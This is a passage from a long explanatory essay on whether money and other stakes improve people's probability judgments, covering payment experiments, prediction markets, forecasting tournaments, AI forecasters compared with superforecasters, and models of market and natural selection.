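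These distortions may also matter less for someone like a weather forecaster. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports from four similar experiments that incentives biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about outside events.

### Predicting one's own memory

The experiments in *Reducing cheap talk?* concern predictions that people can make come true. If an experimenter pays students to predict which of 60 words they will remember, a student can memorize six, ignore the other 54, and give the six a 100% chance of being remembered and the rest 0%. Her calibration and resolution would both be perfect. Bröder and colleagues suspect that something like this may have inflated earlier results. In two studies of real exams, students whom researchers paid for accurate estimates of their own marks became less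 overconfident, but only because they did better on the exams without lowering their estimates.

To prevent this, Bröder and colleagues paid everyone for the words they recalled, 5 cents for the first, 6 for the second and so on, so that it always paid to remember as much as possible. Half of the participants could also win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction, and their predictions were worse calibrated than those of the other half.

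| | Average overprediction, predictions unpaid | Average overprediction, predictions paid |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (128 people) | Under 1 point | 14 points |
| Second experiment (129 people) | 1 point | 9 points |

Payment improved resolution somewhat in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. Paid participants still expected to remember words better when they appeared in large type.

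The big weakness of this evidence is that the scoring rule wasn't proper. Like absolute error, it rewards extreme answers. Bröder and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose the rule because it was simple. Since the payments weren't for calibration, the experiments don't show that paying for calibration makes it worse.

The rule doesn't fully explain the results either. For a word that someone is 40% sure of recalling, the most profitable answer is 0%. People recalled fewer than half of the words, so the rule rewarded lower predictions on many of them, yet the average prediction went up. This looks more like the optimism that Lebreton and colleagues found when people could gain. Bröder and colleagues also cite a study in which payment made people's 90% ranges even narrower than usual, apparently because it put people in a good mood.

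They are less convinced that payment improves resolution, partly because a later brain-imaging experiment, *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, didn't find the effect. However, that experiment paid for correct choices, not for accurate confidence. Lebreton and colleagues also found no improvement when they paid for correct choices, so the two results agree.

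### Telling people how the payment works

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) gave students the right answer as part of the question. They told students, for example, that a red urn had an 8 in 10 chance of being selected, and asked how likely the red urn was to be selected.

Under the scheme, a student's chance of winning \$8 was one minus the Brier score of their answer. Paying with chances instead of dollars is meant to remove distortion from risk aversion. The only outcomes are \$8 or nothing, so even a very cautious person should want the highest overall chance of the \$8.

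| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance, if red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students heard that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for every possible answer, while another saw no figures. Students who saw the figures stated something other than the true probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the gap was larger, at 52.8% versus 20.3%, and the false answers from students who saw the figures tended toward 50%.

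The table suggests why. Moving from 80% to 70% loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, which looks attractive to anyone who ignores how likely each outcome is. One student explained that staying at 50% would win three times out of four whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers to 32.5%. Another group, which learned the figures gradually from feedback after each round, gave false answers 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two.

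These students had just read the true probability, so the problem was in their reports. Someone who saw only the reports would have thought many of them underconfident. Danz and colleagues show that such misreporting can mislead researchers. They repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women about their results in a competition. The difference appeared again when participants didn't see how the payment worked, but vanished when they did.

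*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the middle, which makes an error of analysis unlikely, but it wasn't a new experiment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, from the 190 Research Blog, describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking people. But Danz and colleagues cite several earlier laboratory studies in which paid reports of beliefs were better than unpaid ones.

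The experiment by Danz and colleagues suggests that people may be most honest when they trust a general assurance that honesty pays. Of the 60 students who saw no figures, only one asked for the payment rule afterward. The experiment doesn't show that payment is worse than no payment, because both groups were playing for the same \$8.

### Partisans who know better

Payment has worked most clearly on questions of political fact. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to questions such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and each side's answers tend to favor its own party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether people believed their answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In the first of two experiments, some people only answered the questions, while others also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift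 card, in which each right answer improved their chances (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). Payment reduced the gaps between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to the working paper, as quoted by Econlib (2013).

A raffle ticket had a larger effect here than a month's income did in Nairobi. Unless people looked up the answers, they couldn't have learned anything about unemployment from the raffle, so most of the change must have been in what they reported or how hard they tried to remember. Without the raffle, some people presumably knew the right answer but gave one that favored their party, while others may have had no idea and guessed whatever suited their party.

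Bullock and colleagues could reach the second group because they also paid people for answering "don't know", which could earn them more than guessing. They found that people often recognize how little they know. This is some evidence of good calibration, because people who gave definite answers without being paid were privately less sure than they sounded.

In two nationally representative surveys, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that money also reduced partisan differences in what people reported about the economy. On-screen messages that appealed to people to be accurate, without offering payment, did too. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for an opinion unless something motivates them to read it differently. If so, money helped partly by making clear that the question was factual.

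The remaining 40% or so of the gap is harder to interpret. The payments may have been too small to outweigh some people's party loyalty, or those people may have believed their answers. Someone who is sincerely wrong about unemployment will give the same wrong answer for a gift card as for free, just as the overconfident bettors did. A smaller gap between the parties also doesn't necessarily mean that either side knows more, and the surveys didn't collect probabilities, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

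### Executives and other people who must answer for their judgments

Laboratory payments are small compared with what people risk in their careers. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) analyzes more than 13,300 forecasts that chief financial officers and other senior finance executives made over ten years. Each forecast included a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the US stock market's return over the following year. The return fell within the range 36% of the time.

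That figure is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests. All the executives who answered in the same quarter were predicting the same return, so a crash like the one in 2008, which fell within the ten years, could prove hundreds of them wrong at once. But 36% is still far below 80%. The executives lost nothing when a survey answer was wrong, but two other findings make it hard to argue that they just hadn't bothered to think. Executives who were overconfident about the stock market tended to be overconfident about their own companies too, and those companies invested more and borrowed more. They seem to have taken the same narrow view of what could happen when making decisions where they had a lot to lose.

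A company doesn't usually dismiss its finance chief for forecasting too narrow a range for the stock market, and the finance chief gets only one result a year to learn from. So the executives had large stakes in their work but little of the selection or feedback that might have corrected this kind of judgment.

Having to justify a judgment is another kind of stake, and employers can change it more easily than salaries. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, entitled to ask, and interested in both accuracy and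 how people reached their judgment.

People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, which spares them the trouble of thinking, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people read a stranger's answers to part of a personality test and predicted the rest. Those who knew before reading the answers that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and more appropriately confident than those who found out afterward or never had to explain.

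Careful thinking can still lead to mistakes. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people held accountable for their judgments gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

### When does money help?

Much of this evidence would be explained if money helps only when people aren't trying hard enough or when some other motive distorts what they say. The surveys of partisans fit this hypothesis well, since loyalty was the other motive and a small payment outweighed it. The Nairobi results mostly fit too, but extra effort was enough for the trick arithmetic and not for the cancer question. The first condition should therefore be narrowed to cases where people aren't trying hard enough and trying harder would improve their answers.

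The idea that payment works by buying effort is harder to reconcile with how little the amount seems to matter. Bigger payments should usually work better, but they didn't in the studies of the conjunction fallacy, and they didn't improve resolution any further in the study by Lebreton and colleagues. An unpaid appeal also worked on partisans. A payment may sometimes act mainly as a signal that accuracy is wanted, in which case a sentence asking for accuracy could work as well and cost less. For the Nairobi students, the amount did matter, at least for effort. They spent no more time on a question for \$1.30 than for nothing, but considerably more for \$130.

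The word "otherwise" is also too optimistic. Money made calibration worse when the prospect of a gain made already overconfident people more confident, and seeing the details of a proper payment scheme made students less truthful about a number they had just read. In the second case, the payment itself created the rival motive, because students were tempted to insure against the less likely urn.

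The hypothesis could become true by definition. Whenever money fails, one can say that people already had enough effort and honesty, and whenever it works, that they lacked one or the other. To avoid this, an experimenter would need to measure effort and honesty independently of whether payment works, for example by timing the answers and checking whether they change when people are asked to be accurate without being paid. The hypothesis could then be proved wrong. If people's answers don't change after such an appeal, and taking longer doesn't make them more accurate, paying them shouldn't improve their calibration, however large the sum, though showing them a table of their past forecasts still might.

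## Forecasting tournaments, play money and real money

The payment experiments tested people one at a time. A group can be better calibrated than most of its members because their errors partly cancel out, so money might improve a group's forecast even if it doesn't improve anybody's judgment. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, are the usual example of group forecasting. Some use real money and others use points, so researchers can compare the two.

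### How a market and a poll produce a probability

When many people trade tickets that pay \$1 if it rains, the price moves until buyers and sellers balance, and people usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance of rain.

This reading works well if traders bet like Kelly's gambler, who splits his wealth in proportion to his credences. Suppose Ada has \$100 and thinks rain is 30% likely, while Ben has \$300 and thinks it is 90% likely. The price will be the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, which is 75 cents. If it rains, Ben's wealth grows to \$360 and Ada's shrinks to \$40, so Ben has more influence on the next price. If it stays dry, Ben has \$120 left and Ada has \$280. Traders who have been more accurate therefore gain influence over the price. Points would work as well as dollars if people traded them as carefully.

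With other ways of betting, the price can differ widely from traders' average belief. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Manski about traders who stake everything they have on one side. If a contract that pays $1 when it rains costs 60 cents, the people betting on rain put up 60% of the money. If everyone has the same amount, 60% of the traders think rain is more than 60% likely and the rest think it is less likely. Their average credence could be about 36%, if the first group is only just above 60% and the second is certain of a dry day, or about 84%, if the first group is certain of rain and the second is only just below 60%.

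A scored poll asks people for their probabilities directly. The organizers track each person's Brier scores, average the latest forecasts, and can give more weight to people with good records. They may also push the average away from 50%, because it can understate the forecasters' combined evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% for rain, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that alone makes rain 70% likely. Their average is 70%, but the three pieces together make rain about 93% likely.

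### Play money against real money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two websites' prices for 208 American football games. On TradeSports, people gambled with their own money. On NewsFutures, people traded with play money, which the site gave them for free and topped up if they ran low. The richest players could use their play money to bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so players had an incentive to do well but could not lose real money.

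| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favorite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favorites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Average log score | −0.631 | −0.631 |

Someone who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, so neither market had much predictive power, but both sets of prices were close to the actual winning rates. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects canceled out. Real money gives people a better reason to look for information. But it also gives more influence to people who are rich for other reasons, such as an inheritance, while people can get rich in play money only by predicting well.

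Another explanation is that the play-money traders relied on the odds bookmakers publish for football games. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, attribute this suggestion to Rosenbloom and Notz, who also found no significant difference in accuracy between real-money and play-money markets for North American team sports. Real-money markets did better at predicting whether the US stock market would rise or fall each day, and at predicting a small set of other events, including elections and tennis matches. Rosenbloom and Notz thought that well-informed people might prefer real-money markets for these events because they could profit from what they knew.

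Gruca and colleagues tested this on 19 films, whose earnings bookmakers are less likely to cover. They compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game, with the Iowa Electronic Market, which uses real money. The errors they list for each film average about 31% for the play-money forecasts of box-office revenue and about 41% for the real-money forecasts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the real-money market was a weak test of high stakes, because in nine of the 19 cases all the traders were business students who had received \$5 or \$10 to trade with as part of a course. The study also measured errors in dollar amounts, not calibration.

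Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, made a fairer comparison by using 44,169 trading observations from a single website, iPredict, where people could trade with either kind of money. Overall, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. When they compared contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

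This is the best evidence here that money helps. But it doesn't show that financial stakes improved anyone's judgment, because people with better information may have chosen to trade for real money. Nor does it show that play money produces poor calibration, since a market can be just as well calibrated but less accurate because its forecasts have lower resolution.

### What prices mean on Kalshi and Polymarket

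Prediction markets have become much larger since those studies. Kalshi, which US regulators license, and Polymarket, which uses a digital currency tied to the dollar, now provide records of hundreds of millions of trades.

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that prices predicted fairly well how often events happened, especially shortly before a market closed. But they found a *favorite–longshot bias*, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely ones cost slightly too little. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts would mean they paid off 2% of the time instead of 5%.

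A very small error in probability can produce a big loss. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades. Buyers lost about 19 cents of every dollar they spent on tickets priced below 10 cents. Yet those tickets paid off only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and an expected calibration error of 0.0023 would look excellent in a calibration table. These figures imply that the average ticket cost about 1.2 cents and paid off about once in a hundred times.

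Even that loss is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The result also depends on how the bets are grouped. Polymarket lists several contracts under one event, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots lose 6.3% if every contract counts equally but gain 4.1% if every event does. The bias is clear for politics and cryptocurrency but not for sports.

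Losing money doesn't seem to have stopped traders from buying long shots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on them, and that those who had often bought them before kept doing so. These traders may not be miscalibrated, though. They may know that a long shot is a bad bet but enjoy the chance of winning a hundred times its price, as people do with lottery tickets.

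Other errors are much bigger. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted curves relating prices to outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices stay too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out. Weather prices in the last day or two are too extreme. Across all times before the outcome, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

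For politics on Kalshi, Le found that prices were less reliable in large trades than in small ones. By the slope of Le's curves alone, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 73% in trades of a single contract and 81% in trades of more than 100. Trade size made little difference for other subjects, and the political result wasn't robust on Polymarket. This is only weak evidence against the idea that risking more money improves calibration, because a large trade isn't necessarily a large stake for a rich trader.

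Real money can also distort a price in a way that points don't. Suppose an event a year away is 97% likely and the ticket costs 95 cents. Buying it earns about 2% on average, which may be less than a savings account pays, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Bürgi and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for earlier findings about contracts with a long time to run. It can't easily explain the bias in their own data, which cover only the last ten days of each contract.

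### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Tetlock and a fellow psychologist, Barbara Mellers, helped lead the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It paid them a flat amount for taking part, regardless of accuracy, but they had other reasons to try, including a public ranking and the chance to join an elite group.

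Mellers and colleagues described the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They tested three ways of improving forecasts:

- **Training** taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases.
- **Teams** let people share information and argue about their reasons.
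- **Tracking** took the top 2% of forecasters after the first year and put them together in elite teams. These people became known as *superforecasters*.

Training, teaming and tracking all improved both calibration and resolution. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years. The project randomly assigned people to training and teams, so keener people signing up probably doesn't fully explain those benefits. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, cites this research as evidence that teams consistently outperform individuals. The benefit of tracking is harder to interpret because the superforecasters had both better records and better teammates.

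The trained and untrained volunteers received the same payment, so an extra financial stake can't explain the difference between them. An hour's instruction was enough to produce some improvement. The project shows that people can forecast well without losing money when they are wrong. It doesn't show that they would do so without any incentive, because competing for a place in the ranking is an incentive.

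In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), another study from the project, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events in either a play-money market, which ranked them by earnings, or a poll, which ranked them by Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts. But polls of people working in teams beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and people with good records, then corrected the average for miscalibration. The advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

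This experiment weakens the argument that only trading can reveal what a crowd knows, but it doesn't settle whether money matters, because neither side had real money at stake. Changing how the forecasts were combined reversed the result.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

A ranking can also encourage dishonesty, even if it uses a proper score. Suppose 50 forecasters all think that each of ten unrelated events has an 80% chance of happening. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 2% chance of getting the prize in a random draw. A forecaster who instead says 90% for each event beats everyone else if at least nine happen, and loses to everyone otherwise.

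| What she says | Brier score she expects | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, like everyone else | 0.16 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 38% |

Exaggerating slightly worsens her expected score but makes her almost 19 times as likely to win. The scoring rule is still proper, but she wants the prize, which depends on beating other people rather than on the score itself.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler showed theoretically that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically move her forecasts toward 0% or 100%. This makes her look overconfident even if she is well calibrated. Anyone who understands her motives can partly undo the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler also designed a scoring system that shares rewards so that forecasters again do best by reporting honestly.

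A prize can tempt the leading forecaster to move his forecasts toward the crowd's, as MacKay did in the football tournament, and tempt those behind him to move theirs away from it. A bigger prize would make both temptations stronger.

This is also a reason not to read too much into who wins a short contest. The winner may have been a better forecaster, or may have exaggerated their forecasts and been lucky.

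### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on standard forecasting questions. The strongest are usually systems built around language models, rather than a chatbot answering by itself. Cassi, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model combine them.

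ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as stock prices and counts of violent conflicts. The other half come from four forecasting websites. Its main measure is an index equal to 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score, with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these figures:

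| Forecaster | ForecastBench index, fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time for Cassi's system and about 15% of the time for each of the others. These tests don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. On the questions from forecasting websites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

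The Institute acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. It estimates how difficult each set was, but this estimate becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The objection is reasonable, given how much teams helped in the original project, though Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' services. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Harford wrote in October that the Institute was still collecting more human forecasts.

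A more recent comparison avoids this problem by giving humans and machines the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the humans gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the bots, so the humans typically gave the right outcome a probability only about 0.3% higher, in relative terms. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average was −20.03, a relative difference of about 22%.

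In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, so adding forecasters doesn't help if most of them are poor.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, 2026, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and withdraws an opinion from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. The cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a big part in every forecasting competition. The Metaculus team comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who happened to come first.

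Except for agents that trade with real money, these systems have nothing obvious to lose when a forecast is wrong. If good forecasting requires stakes, the stakes behind their forecasts must be someone else's.

### How much do AI forecasters copy the crowd?

ForecastBench provides a way to test this. For each question from a forecasting website, forecasters can see the crowd's probability from ten days before their own forecasts are due. Some of these probabilities are market prices and others come from scored polls. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do by submitting the crowd's probability unchanged.

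| Forecaster | Index on website questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the crowd's number | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the crowd's number | 68.1 |
| Anyone copying the crowd's number | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the crowd's forecast. Seeing it improved their results by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying. By this measure, Cassi could have achieved about four-fifths of its lead over always answering 50% by submitting the crowd's forecast it was given.

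That doesn't mean Cassi copied. Two good forecasters will often give similar answers because they have seen the same news. There is stronger evidence of copying for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. Good Judgment quotes an earlier finding by the Institute that the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the crowd and that none demonstrably did better, after allowing for the number of tests. This is less damning than it sounds, because the entries were scored against a more accurate number than the one Dominus describes. He says they were compared with the crowd's number that the forecasters saw, but the score he uses compares them with the crowd's number on the day their forecasts were due. The later number had an average Brier score of 0.077, compared with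 0.084 for the earlier one, so an entry could improve on the number it had received and still score worse than the later one. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to beating the later number convincingly.

The superforecasters could see the crowd's forecast too, and some used it. One wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. If an AI system that uses the crowd's forecast is only borrowing the crowd's accuracy, the same is partly true of the superforecasters it competes with.

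Many people in the crowd had no money at stake in their forecasts, which came from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Polymarket uses real money, but Manifold is best known for play money, and the other two ask people for probabilities instead of bets. A system that copies these forecasts is mostly borrowing other people's judgment, much of it formed with only their reputations at risk. Comparing the results for Polymarket questions with those for the other sites would help show whether money made a difference, but the published totals combine all four.

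Taking away the crowd's number also takes away information. A language model whose training ended months ago may not know that a candidate has withdrawn or a war has ended, while a price will reflect that news within hours. This missing information alone could explain the fall from 68.1 to 51.5. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experimenter would have to give a model real-money prices for some questions and equally accurate play-money prices for others. It is hard to see why the model would do better with the real-money prices.

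The questions from data series are a bigger problem for the borrowed-stakes argument, because a forecaster can answer many of them from how often something has happened before, without knowing what any bettor thinks. AI systems did at least as well on these questions as on the others. They matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, two months before the Institute announced that they had probably done so overall, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list. Some of the series are stock prices, which come from people with money at stake, but counts of violent conflicts don't.

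AI systems' borrowing from bettors is easiest to see in interest rate forecasts. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers for one forecast, and in this case the trackers reflect real money. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is a rate cut in September 2025, to which they gave a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast can't show whether 100% was better calibrated than 92%.

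Many questions have no market price for an AI system to copy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Prediction markets seldom cover these, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This would follow from the borrowed-stakes argument, but a simpler explanation is that the models of the time didn't fully understand conditional questions. Experts Alexander consulted expected the systems to improve gradually as they became more capable. If that happens while markets still don't cover such questions, the improvement can't come from copying prices.

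## Does selection by consequences produce accurate beliefs?

The borrowed-stakes argument assumes that people with something to lose end up with accurate beliefs because consequences weed out inaccurate ones. Biologists and economists have modeled this process mathematically, and in the simplest models it works very well.

### When natural selection follows Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The *replicator equation*, a basic model of natural selection, has the same form. Multiply each type's share of the population by its fitness, meaning the average number of descendants it leaves, and rescale:

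$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)} \qquad\qquad x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}$$

On the left, $H_i$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. On the right, $x_i$ is a type's share now, $x_i'$ is its share in the next generation, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Shalizi (2009) and Harper (2009) independently pointed out the match in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, respectively.

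A hypothetical plant lives for one year and makes two kinds of seed, one that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years. Type A plants make 80% wet-year seeds, type B plants make 40%, and the two types start out equally common.

| | Type A's share of the plants | Wet-year seeds, as a share of all seeds |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 60% |
| After a wet year | 67% | 67% |
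| After a second wet year | 80% | 72% |
| After a dry year | 57% | 63% |

A statistician who used Bayes's rule would get the same numbers. If she began by considering two hypotheses equally likely, that 80% of years are wet and that 40% are, the first column would be her credence in the 80% hypothesis and the second would be her forecast for the following year, though the plants themselves make no forecasts. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) draws the same distinction between models in which individuals reason by Bayes's rule and models in which the update is part of the equation.

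The match requires each type's fitness to be proportional to the probability it "gave" to the weather. If dry-year seeds also survived in wet years, the plants that produced the most dry-year seeds would spread however often it rained. Harper notes that Bayes's rule is only a special case of the replicator equation, partly because a type's fitness can also depend on what the rest of the population does.

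Even when the match holds, selection can only choose among the types that exist. Suppose 60% of years are wet. The original half-and-half population, with 60% wet-year seeds, was perfectly adjusted to that climate. But type B grows slightly faster than type A in the long run, so after 60 wet years and 40 dry ones it makes up about 91% of the plants, and the share of wet-year seeds has fallen to 43%. Selection has mostly replaced an accurate mixture with type B, which is inaccurate but less so than type A. A mutant that made 60% wet-year seeds would outgrow both types, but Shalizi points out that Bayesian updating corresponds to selection without any such source of new variation.

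### Which traders end up with the money

Markets can work in the same way. In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), traders bet on one of two outcomes in each period, and each trader's share of total wealth changes exactly as Bayes's rule would change the probability that the trader's beliefs are correct. If one trader's beliefs are correct, that trader eventually owns nearly all the wealth, and the price becomes correct too.

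This happy ending requires traders to be equally patient. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among traders who care equally about the future, the accurate ones prosper and the inaccurate ones lose their place in the market. When patience varies, Blume and Easley rank traders by a *survival index*:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_{s} \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_s^i}$$

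Here $\beta_i$ measures how patient trader $i$ is. In the simplest version of the model, it is the fraction of her wealth she reinvests each period instead of spending. The sum measures how far her credences $\rho_s^i$ are from the true probabilities $\rho_s$, and equals the amount by which her average log score falls short of a perfect forecaster's. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually has almost nothing.

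Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%.

| Trader | Credence in rain | Share of wealth reinvested | Log of that share | Penalty for inaccuracy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 95% | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 99% | −0.010 | 0.028 | −0.038 |

The overconfident trader wins, because thrift more than makes up for bad forecasts. From then on, a rain ticket sells for about 80 cents instead of 70.

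The market can also ruin people who get the right answer slowly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who all learn by Bayes's rule and whose prior beliefs all allow for the truth. Traders who start with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and they lose out to the others even though they eventually find the truth too. Under a formula in Blume and Easley's later survey, each extra quantity divides a trader's relative wealth by roughly the square root of the number of periods, which is a factor of about 100 after 10,000 periods.

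Some economists have argued that reckless traders can survive as a group because a lucky few get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this a misuse of the law of large numbers. Suppose 1,000 people like Cleo each stake everything, in every round, on a separate event with a 70% chance, at even odds. Their expected wealth grows by 40% a round, reaching about 24,000 times the starting amount after 30 rounds. But there is only about a 2% chance that any of them has any money left by then, and the high average comes from that unlikely outcome.

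Accurate traders are at greater risk in what economists call an *incomplete* market, where people can't trade on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes one with a single asset that always doubles the money invested in it. Two buyers start with equal wealth. One knows the true return, while the other keeps expecting the asset to triple her money, even though she is wrong every time. The optimist saves more because she expects a higher return. Under the preferences Blume and Easley assume, she saves three-eighths of her wealth each period and the accurate buyer saves a quarter. After ten periods, the accurate buyer has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

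Blume and Easley acknowledge that this example is contrived. If the two could also trade a ticket that paid only when the asset tripled, the optimist would keep buying it and would soon go broke. Without that ticket, her error loses her no money, and it makes her thrifty, which makes her rich. In *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013), the less informed person does learn by Bayes's rule, but when people can trade only a risk-free bond, she still gains wealth while the better-informed person borrows up to the limit.

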